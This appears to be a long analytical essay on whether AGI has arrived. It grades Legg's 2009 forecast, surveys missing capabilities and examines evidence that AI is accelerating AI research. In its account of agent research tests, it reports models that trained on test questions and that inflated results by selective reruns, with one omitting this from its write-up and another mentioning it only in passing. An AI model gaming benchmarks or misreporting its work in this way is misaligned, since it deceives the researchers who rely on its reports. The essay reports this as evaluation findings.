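In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from the same month, argued that AGI had arrived by using the criteria its author would probably have set in 2018, before GPT-2: novel reasoning, planning and the pursuit of goals. By 2026 the newest models could do all three. Using older criteria is a sensible way to avoid raising the standard each time a machine meets it. But the author reconstructed these criteria from memory eight years later, and they don't specify how well a system must perform, so even GPT-4's limited planning ability in 2023 would have met the planning criterion.

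The claim reached the wider public in September. After the release of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived. Both had a commercial interest in the claim, and the AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference, pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test.

A better argument for their side, which neither of them gave, is that Legg requires a machine to match the median person on every task, and nobody requires that of a person. Half of all scores fall below the median by definition, so a typical person falls short of it on about half of all tasks. A machine that met Legg's standard would be more capable than almost any individual. If a colleague who can't draw, can't navigate and forgets names still counts as generally intelligent, then a few strange weaknesses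 should not disqualify a model that writes better code than most programmers.

Human weaknesses differ from person to person, whereas some of the models' weaknesses are in things nearly every adult can do, such as remembering last week's work. This matters in practice because an employer can usually make up for one person's weakness by hiring someone else, but can't make up for a weakness that every copy of a model shares by adding more copies. Critics who think this standard for human-level AI is too strict still consider the difference a quibble.

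Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, but in this dispute he used his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which lists ten tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester is right that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage wrote the list before Astra existed, so they set the bar too high from the start rather than raising it in response to the model.

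Legg rejected the claim using OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system able to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He doubted that Astra could do this. He works for a competitor, so his denial is no more impartial than Brockman's claim, but the data on real work support him.

Later results have undermined other objections. In September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they appeared, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd listed novel research among the things models did worse than experts, which is no longer true in parts of mathematics. His other examples, leading a company and making a sandwich, remain stronger.

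### Can anyone test the prediction about sceptics?

Many people now deny that AGI has arrived, as Legg half-jokingly predicted sceptics would. Their denials are almost no evidence either way, because sceptics would probably deny AGI even if it were present. If they are certain to deny it when it is absent and 90% likely to deny it when it is present, someone who starts with a 50% credence that AGI is absent should raise it to only 53% after hearing the denials.

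Legg's joking prediction about sceptics can be tested once a sceptic commits to a threshold in advance, as Marcus has done twice. If a model scores 100% on the Hendrycks list, or completes eight of the ten tasks in the bet, and Marcus still says it isn't AGI, Legg will have been right about at least one sceptic. Until then the joke is awkward, because Legg is himself among the most prominent people denying that AGI has arrived.

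### Scoring the forecast

Like Legg's forecast, the *State of AI Report 2026* leaves out a definition. It ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI, an omission Lee (2026) criticizes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The fairest way to grade Legg's forecast is against several thresholds.

| Threshold | Reached by the end of 2025? | Reached by December 2026? | Verdict on 2025 as the date |
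|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging, in *Levels of AGI* | Yes, by 2023 | Yes | Too late |
| The 2018 criteria in *AGI is Here* | Arguably | Yes, according to its author | About right |
| Competent, in *Levels of AGI* | Doubtful | Arguably | Slightly early, or still open |
| Minimal AGI | No | No, according to Legg | Too early |
| 100% on the Hendrycks score | No, 57% | No score published | Too early |
| Full AGI | No | No | Too early |
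| Outperforming 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | No | No | Too early, perhaps by decades |

Minimal AGI is the closest match to what Legg wrote in 2009, so his most likely year was probably too early. But his 90% interval runs to 2036, which would include even full AGI if his current dates are right. The interval would end too early for the last row if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050.

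Missing the most likely year is very weak evidence against a probabilistic forecast. On the curve rebuilt from Legg's mode and mean, the chance of AGI arriving in 2025 itself was only about 7%, so he should have expected it to arrive in some other year. A more informative test compares the outcome's probability on his curve with its probability on the very vague forecast described earlier, which spreads probability evenly over the powers of ten from 1 to 10,000 years.

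| Outcome | Chance on Legg's curve | Chance on the vague forecast | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2025 | 7% | 0.7% | Legg, 10 to 1 |
| AGI arrives in 2028 | 6% | 0.6% | Legg, 10 to 1 |
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | 49% | 69% | The vague forecast, 1.4 to 1 |
| No AGI by the end of 2036 | 9% | 64% | The vague forecast, 7 to 1 |

If AGI arrived in 2028, it would support Legg's curve as strongly as if it had arrived in 2025. The absence of AGI so far is only slight evidence against the curve, and most of the evidence that could discredit it would come in the next ten years.

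Even ten to one would be less impressive than it sounds. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, scattered over many decades, so some were bound to land close to the right date. People remember Legg's forecast partly because it now looks good. He did publish it early and hold to it while most of his field disagreed, which sets him apart from someone picked out afterwards for one lucky guess. But a single arrival date can't show how much of his success was skill.

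## What is still missing, and does it need new algorithms?

A machine fails Legg's test for minimal AGI if it can't do something that people typically can, so the date now depends on which abilities current systems lack. In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, listed six unsolved research problems: learning continually, learning from few examples, planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, reliability, and generalisation, which means coping with things unlike the training data. Bouchard argued that language models had made no progress on any of them.

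Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and runs Google DeepMind, gave a similar list in an April 2026 conversation, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). He named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency as unsolved, but he expected AGI in about 2030. He and Bouchard largely agree about what is missing but disagree about how much new science it will take.

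### Learning after training

A language model stops learning when its developer finishes training it. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the context window (the text the model can read at one time) and is lost after the conversation unless other software saves it. Developers could keep training the model on new material, but this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

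A very small network can show the cause. It multiplies two inputs by the weights w1 and w2 and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Its developer then trains it only on a second problem, with inputs 1 and 0 and the answer 3. Because the second input is 0, training changes only w1, which rises to 3, and the network's answer to the first problem becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both problems. Replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones, would find those weights if the developer still had the old data.

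Larger models do not seem to forget less. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting for most abilities. The training method, the data and the ability tested mattered more.

A small change to training may reduce forgetting where making the model larger does not. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to words that never appear in the new training text. The usual training method, Adam, divides each weight's correction by the typical size of its recent corrections plus a tiny constant, ε. If the corrections are around 10^-6 and ε is 10^-8, the weight moves by 99% of a full step, even though the new text contains almost no information about it. With ε at 10^-4,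 it moves by 1%. Han and colleagues changed one line of code to raise ε only in the layer that scores possible next words. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Training was unstable in the eighth. The fix works only when the new text lacks much of the old vocabulary, and it does not help a model decide which of the day's events are worth learning.

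Engineers mostly avoid the problem by keeping the model's weights fixed and letting it take notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this on 97 tasks that required knowledge the model lacked. Without notes, the agent succeeded on about 6% of attempts. Notes from its own experience raised this to 10%, and notes from instructions to 17%. But the agent kept only 65% of the solutions it had found through instruction, compared with 88% of those from experience, so a system can lose old skills even when its weights don't change.

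Hassabis agreed with his interviewer that the current methods are "duct tape". He said a million tokens (the pieces of text or image that a model reads) hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of waking life (16 hours a day) would take about 1.4 billion tokens, and the model would still have to find the few that matter for its current decision.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests learning on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. The best of 17 combinations of model and software passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

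However, those totals could reflect unreliability as easily as an inability to learn. An agent that learned nothing, but had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reached, would finish all five about 24% of the time and clear about 46% of the levels, which is almost exactly the best agent's record. The effect of feedback is more informative. Getting a diagnosis of their mistakes and a chance to revise raised agents' completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

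*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses the problem that a stronger model may do better without learning anything. Its tasks share a hidden pattern that no model could know in advance, so an agent has to discover it to benefit. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine learning research tasks and measures how much the material they kept from earlier tasks changes their later work. Comparisons like these are the right way to measure the gap, but they are too new to show a trend. The best comparison over time is still the Hendrycks score, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for storing memories.

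### Learning from little data

A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. The psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families and estimated in 1995 that children hear between 13 and 45 million words by age four. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, Yann LeCun said in a September 2026 keynote that a typical language model trains on about 20 trillion words. That is 440,000 to 1.5 million times as many.

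A larger model can't make up for this, at least according to the scaling equation that Ho and colleagues used, because adding parameters shrinks only the part of the loss that depends on the model's size. Cutting the text from 20 trillion words to 45 million makes the part that depends on data about 120 times as large, if the exponent for data is 0.37, the value from controlled experiments. The equation may not hold over such a wide range. But it describes current training methods, and it suggests that a model that needs as little text as a child would have to learn in some other way.

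LeCun points out that a child also sees. He counts about two million fibres in the two optic nerves, each carrying about one byte a second. Over 16,000 waking hours, or 11 hours a day for four years, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the model's text. (The published version of the talk gives 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours.) He concludes that text alone contains too little information for human-level intelligence.

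This comparison treats an hour of staring at a wall as equal to an hour of watching people talk. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so vision can't fully explain the child's advantage.

Once trained, the newest models can learn some things quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. LeCun's counterexample is that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of recordings have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The 20 hours leave out the teenager's 17 years of seeing and moving, but the companies' recordings contain far more driving than any person will ever do. Larger models have therefore narrowed the gap with human learners for new puzzles on a screen, but much less for physical skills and hardly at all for initial training.

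### Planning at several levels

Hierarchical planning is the ability to plan at several levels of detail. To make a sandwich, for example, a person gets some bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which may mean stepping around obstacles. Planning this way greatly reduces searching. Suppose a job has nine steps with ten options for each. A planner that considers every sequence has a billion to compare. A planner that first divides the job into three stages, with ten ways to do each, has 1,000 rough plans to compare. It then plans the three steps of each stage separately, which adds 1,000 sequences per stage, for a total of 4,000.

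This works only if the planner knows how to divide the job. In the early 1990s, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a reinforcement learning method for doing so, in which high-level managers set goals for the levels below them. But researchers still have no general way for a machine to discover good levels by itself. Language models partly avoid the problem because people have written down millions of plans, and a model can copy the format by listing the main steps of a software project and then expanding each one.

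The best available measure is METR's time horizon. A 27-hour programming task requires some planning, so Bouchard's claim of no progress is hard to defend for programming. The claim is easier to defend for the sandwich example, because people rarely write down how to shift their weight to avoid a cat, and a time horizon in software is no evidence that a model could work that out.

Hassabis gave a simpler example from his chess games against Google's model Gemini, which sometimes identifies a move as a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway. He thought one or two tweaks might fix such gaps. If he is right, this part of the problem may not need a new algorithm.

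### Understanding the world from video

Video, unlike text, has no fixed list of what can come next. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel will predict a faint ball in both places, which matches neither outcome. LeCun's example is a camera panning across a room, where nothing in the current frame determines who will come into view.

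His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers that should represent its important contents, and a second network predicts the later list from the earlier one. The lists can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. If the encoder produced the same list for every video, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so the training also has to keep the lists different. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's approach in May 2026 but found that current models were still brittle.

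French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reported that LeCun told a conference in July that language models were "completely useless, essentially" on video and other sensor signals. That is too strong, since GPT-5 earned some of the points for visual processing on the Hendrycks test, where GPT-4 had earned none. Benjamin Todd, who expects AGI sooner than LeCun does, often cites a prediction LeCun made in 2022. LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this.

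But a machine that correctly answers a question about a table may still be unable to clear one. Physical skill has no standard measure comparable to the time horizon, so the best test is still what robots can do in an unfamiliar house. LeCun notes that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and no robot can yet. Google DeepMind's July 2026 system for controlling a humanoid robot's whole body is an advance towards this, but we still don't know whether the robot understands what it sees well enough to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

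### Reliability

Small error rates compound over a long job. If each step works 99% of the time, a job of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, unreliability would be the most likely reason.

An engineer can sometimes make an unreliable system dependable by running it several times and checking the results, but this works only if the failures are random. In *Learning on the Job*, the agent that kept notes on its own experience succeeded 10.3% of the time on a single attempt and 3.1% of the time on four attempts in a row. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 0.01%. The agent evidently solved a few tasks consistently and failed most of the others consistently, so trying again would have helped much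 less than learning something new.

Newer models are more reliable on tasks of a given length, since METR's horizons for 80% success have grown along with those for 50%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, and both double every 3.6 months, models will complete a task 80% of the time about eight months after they complete it half the time. This is good evidence that better models built with existing methods can close much of the reliability gap. However, METR has not measured 99% horizons, and an employer may need far better than 99% from a system that drives a car or pays invoices.

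### Who expects a new design

LeCun still holds his view. When Gamble asked him in *AI for the Real World* whether current models would reach human-level intelligence, he answered, "Absolutely no." In his September keynote, he urged computer-vision researchers to stop working on language models. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion for the alternative, so he has a financial interest in his position, as the heads of the language-model companies do in theirs.

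Gary Marcus has argued for many years for a hybrid that adds explicit symbols and rules to neural networks, so that a system that has learned a rule will apply it every time. In September 2026 he still denied that AGI had arrived. A language model that writes and runs a program is already a hybrid to some degree, since the program follows its rules exactly. Marcus can fairly count some of the success of such systems as support for hybrids, but it came from adding tools to language models, which is a smaller change than he usually calls for.

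Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, made an argument closer to Legg's. In June 2025 he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and cited the human brain as proof that it exists. Two months later, in Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he predicted that language models would level off and that the next generation would use actor-critic reinforcement learning, one of the three candidates Legg was waiting for neuroscientists to choose between in 2009. By early 2026 language models had become much better at programming, but in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* he still expected a brain-like successor.

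Byrnes also expects little warning. He guesses that once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years to reach superintelligence. One critic replied that a weaker version should come first, and that developers would combine it with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Another argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. Someone else answered that an engineer who copies a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

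I find no decisive reply to the steam engine in that exchange.

 The analogy makes a sudden arrival more plausible, but it is no guide to the date.

Todd expects less to change. In 2025 he argued that four existing trends could carry AI to AGI by about 2030: larger base models, reinforcement learning that trains them to reason, more computation per answer, and better software for agents. He expected all four to continue until 2028 and perhaps 2032, after which money and researchers would run short and progress would slow. He granted that AI might stay weak at loosely defined work that requires a lot of context. He kept this general view in his 2026 articles. METR's results fit both his forecast and his reservation, since the models did best on tasks where a computer could check the answer.

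Hassabis stands between these camps. In April he was sure that today's methods would be part of the final design, and put the odds at about 50-50 that one or two big ideas were still missing. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), in December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he said it would arrive around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. The article attributes his confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents, rather than to a solution to any problem on his list.

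He also sets a high bar. In his "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon'*, a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 has to discover general relativity by itself. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to the minimal kind.

Critics have asked how Hassabis can list unsolved problems and still expect AGI so soon. The two are compatible, but only just. He gives a 50% chance that a large new idea is needed. If that idea is as large as the transformer, it has about a 22% chance of arriving within two and a half years, by Alexander's use of Lindy's rule. If current methods are certain to succeed in that time when no new idea is needed, the overall chance of AGI is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22, or 61%. If they have only a 60% chance, the overall chance falls to 41%, even if a new idea would work immediately. His date therefore depends mostly on the case in which no large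 idea is missing.

### Does a missing ability mean a missing algorithm?

Bouchard treats each missing ability as a separate problem in basic research, so AGI can't arrive until the slowest is solved. Recent history gives reason to doubt this. OpenAI made great progress on deliberate reasoning by combining two existing methods, language models and reinforcement learning. And software that preserved Astra's reasoning between steps closed much of its remaining gap on ARC-AGI-3, so that part of the gap came from outside the model.

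The number of gaps also matters less than whether they are connected. If five gaps each have an even chance of needing a new algorithm, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is only 3%. For Hassabis's even odds to hold, existing methods would need an 87% chance of closing each gap. But if all five have the same cause, the chance that existing methods are enough can be 50% both for each gap and for all five together. The gaps may overlap, because an agent that learned from its mistakes would also become more reliable and need fewer examples.

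A low score can't show that a gap needs a new method, because every ability that scaling later improved started with low scores. The trend as computing increases is better evidence. Suppose experience adds four points to one model's score, and only four to the score of a model trained with a hundred times as much computing. More computing probably wouldn't close the gap, although a small fix like the change to ε still might. The case for a new method would be much stronger if a different design closed the gap with the same data and computing.

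| Gap | Result that would favour a new method |
|---|---|
| Continual learning | The benefit of experience stays flat as models grow, despite notes, replay and further training |
| Data efficiency | Models of every size stall far below a four-year-old's language when they learn from 45 million words |
| Hierarchical planning | Horizons keep growing in software but not in physical work, even with plentiful robot data |
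| Learning from video | A JEPA system learns a household job in 20 hours, and a language-based system with the same data does not |
| Reliability | Horizons for 50% success keep growing while those for 99% do not |

Data efficiency comes closest to meeting its condition, because the scaling equation already predicts that larger models will stall. But a machine could pass Legg's test after wasteful training, as long as it could then do what people do. That includes learning a new job in a few weeks and remembering it, so a missing algorithm for continual learning would delay AGI the most.

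## Can AI shorten the search for better algorithms?

The choice between two years and ten is based on how long past algorithms took to find, and human researchers did almost all of that searching. If AI now does much of it, those past waits are a poor guide to the next one. A problem that would have taken people ten years takes five if research goes twice as fast, and two if it goes five times as fast. The pace may also keep rising. If research runs at twice the old pace today and the pace doubles every year, the same problem takes just over two years.

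### Has research already sped up?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR look at its internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including data on unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

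The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would mean the true speed-up is smaller.

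How much of this comes from AI is less certain. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

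The switch to reasoning models could account for part of the speed-up. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fitted the data best on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so roughly half of METR's baseline period belongs to the slower trend. If progress ran at a speed of 1 in that half and 2.5 in the other, the baseline average would be 1.75, and merely continuing at 2.5 would look like a 1.4-fold speed-up. The public figures can't rule this out, though METR may have done so with evidence that Anthropic redacted.

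Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in the same month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model, Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

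Seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October finding deserves more weight because it rested on a measured trend, while he had models to promote. But both could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without help, so AI's contribution could be growing even while the trend stays steady.

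### Problems with a checkable answer

The most dramatic evidence that AI can shorten a search comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some quantum programs can answer a question about a long string of bits with exponentially fewer reads than any ordinary program, but the known examples need inputs with a special structure. In November 2009, a month before Legg published his forecast, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posted a conjecture that quantum programs can't have an exponential advantage for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

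The conjecture is that any polynomial of degree d and variance ε, whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1, has at least one variable with an influence no smaller than some fixed power of ε/d. A variable's influence measures how much flipping that bit typically changes the polynomial's value. The chance that a quantum program answers "yes" after T reads is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary program can therefore read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. Once the remaining polynomial hardly varies, the program can answer without reading the other bits.

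The startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on the conjecture, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found a proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean certified it, and Aaronson wrote that human experts had since gone through and understood it.

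After 17 unsolved years, Lindy's rule would have given the conjecture about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being solved in the next three days. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI has made such searches thousands of times faster, because people hear about the run that worked and seldom about runs on other problems that found nothing. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research also favour successes. If a system solves one famous problem in fifty within three days and makes no progress on the rest, the typical wait for a solution has hardly changed.

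Another result from 2026 is closer to what Legg was waiting for, because it is an algorithm. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations. Decades of earlier work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication. For n = 10,000, the lower exponent would by itself cut the number of operations by a factor of three. But the exponent leaves out constant factors, which in methods of this kind are often large enough to cancel the gain at any practical size.

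Both problems suited an automated search because researchers had defined exactly what counted as a solution, and a computer could check a candidate without running an experiment. Under these conditions, a program can quickly reject enormous numbers of wrong ideas and reliably identify a right one when it finds it.

Nobody can specify in advance what an algorithm for continual learning should look like, or prove that it will let a model remember a month's work, so researchers have to train a model to find out. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and some methods show their advantage only in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

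Some improvements to learning are nevertheless easy to test. Testing Han and colleagues' one-line change to the Adam training method took only ordinary training runs and a measure of forgetting, so AI agents could easily try thousands of variations on it. AI should shorten the search most for missing algorithms that are this easy to test.

### Asking agents to invent a training method

Three studies tested how well agents do AI research by themselves. In the easiest assignment, each agent received a language model that had completed only its first stage of training, and had to improve its score on a benchmark by any means available. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, the best agent reached an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for versions that human teams had trained, so the agent achieved 36% of the improvement that the human teams did. Scores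 had more than doubled within months, but some agents had cheated by training on the test questions.

Agents can do well on that assignment by applying known methods competently. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test that required a new method. The test was based on a paper by human researchers about self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The paper was too recent to be in the training data of the two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access, and had to develop a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared each model's gain over the existing method with SDPO's.

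On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for time and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that smaller gain seemed to come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) put Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

Both models had exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the good ones. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, by chance alone, average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A lab that used these agents would have to repeat their experiments, which would use up some of the time the agents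 save.

Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the paper, so the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The test covered only one invention and compared the agents' work with a published success. Most human teams given the same chips and instruction would presumably have fallen short too. But SDPO is a modest advance compared with the transformer or temporal-difference learning, so agents that can't match it are unlikely to find a missing building block without help.

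Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different design, called shadow evaluation. They gave an agent ample resources and the central question of a good paper that was not yet public. The paper's researchers then judged the agent's output. This avoids a weakness of submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers are overworked and inconsistent and nobody counts the rejected attempts. The agents did all the engineering for two such questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may favour their own approach. However, they are also best able to spot a result that looks finished but doesn't answer the question.

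These failures are compatible with a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The company's researchers can choose the questions, discard the bad results and leave the programming to agents, so research can go faster even if the agents have no original ideas. METR also had data on unreleased models, and the two main AI systems Epoch tested were already out of date when it published. The studies are therefore better evidence against full automation than against a speed-up.

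### How much do experiments limit the pace?

An idea for a learning method is of little use until somebody has tested it, and testing takes computing power. A lab that can spend 10^27 operations a year on experiments, and needs 10^24 to test an idea convincingly, can test 1,000 ideas a year. If one untested idea in 10,000 is the missing algorithm, the average wait is ten years. AI agents that propose ten times as many ideas of the same quality don't shorten the wait, because the lab can still test only 1,000 a year. The wait falls to two years if agents pick ideas that are five times as likely to be the missing algorithm, or find a way to test each idea with a fifth of the computing.

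Recent estimates differ on how tight this limit is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result. She now works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Better algorithms are only part of progress, since training compute grows too. If each contributes half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times. She then assumed that research labour and experiment compute matter equally:

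algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guessed that AI must by now be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging the effect.

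A tenfold speed-up also requires that work AI can't accelerate take up no more than 10% of a researcher's time. If it takes up half, even instant programming could only double output. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR's Thomas Kwa argued for a speed-up above twofold, but noted that some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, that would multiply labour by 4.1 and, by Cotra's formula, double the pace of algorithmic progress. An agent's day is probably worth less on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks take up more of researchers' time as agents do the rest.

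Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the chips that run experiments are a separate input. Tadepalli used a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

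labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI quadruples labour and nothing else changes, progress rises 2.1-fold. If the company also quadruples experiment compute, progress rises fourfold, and the extra compute accounts for nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking compute into account, Tadepalli put AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

An incentive to buy chips is weaker evidence than a record of how the company used them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how labs allocate their compute, which would help to settle the question. The two shares may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused that part of the speed-up too. But a forecaster needs to know whether the speed-up can continue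 when the supply of chips grows more slowly, and Tadepalli's division is more useful for that.

Both formulas assume that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their result depended on how large a useful experiment has to be. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, so a lab could replace much of one with the other. A second version accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, since an experiment may have to be nearly as large as those models to be informative. In that version, labour and compute were complements, so extra researchers soon ran out of useful work without extra chips.

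The next table shows what this disagreement means for a problem that would take human researchers ten years. AI multiplies research labour by ten in every row. In the last row, labour is already plentiful, so progress rises only as fast as experiment compute.

| Assumption | Wait with the same experiment compute | Wait with twice the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute matter equally (Cotra) | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
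| Labour matters slightly more (Tadepalli) | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Compute is a strict limit | 10 years | 5 years |

The first two rows are optimistic for a missing building block, because Cotra and Tadepalli were describing algorithmic progress as a whole, much of which consists of small efficiency gains that researchers can test in small runs. If the benefits of a new learning method appear only at large scale, the last row is closer to the truth, and Legg's search for algorithms also depends on having enough hardware to test them.
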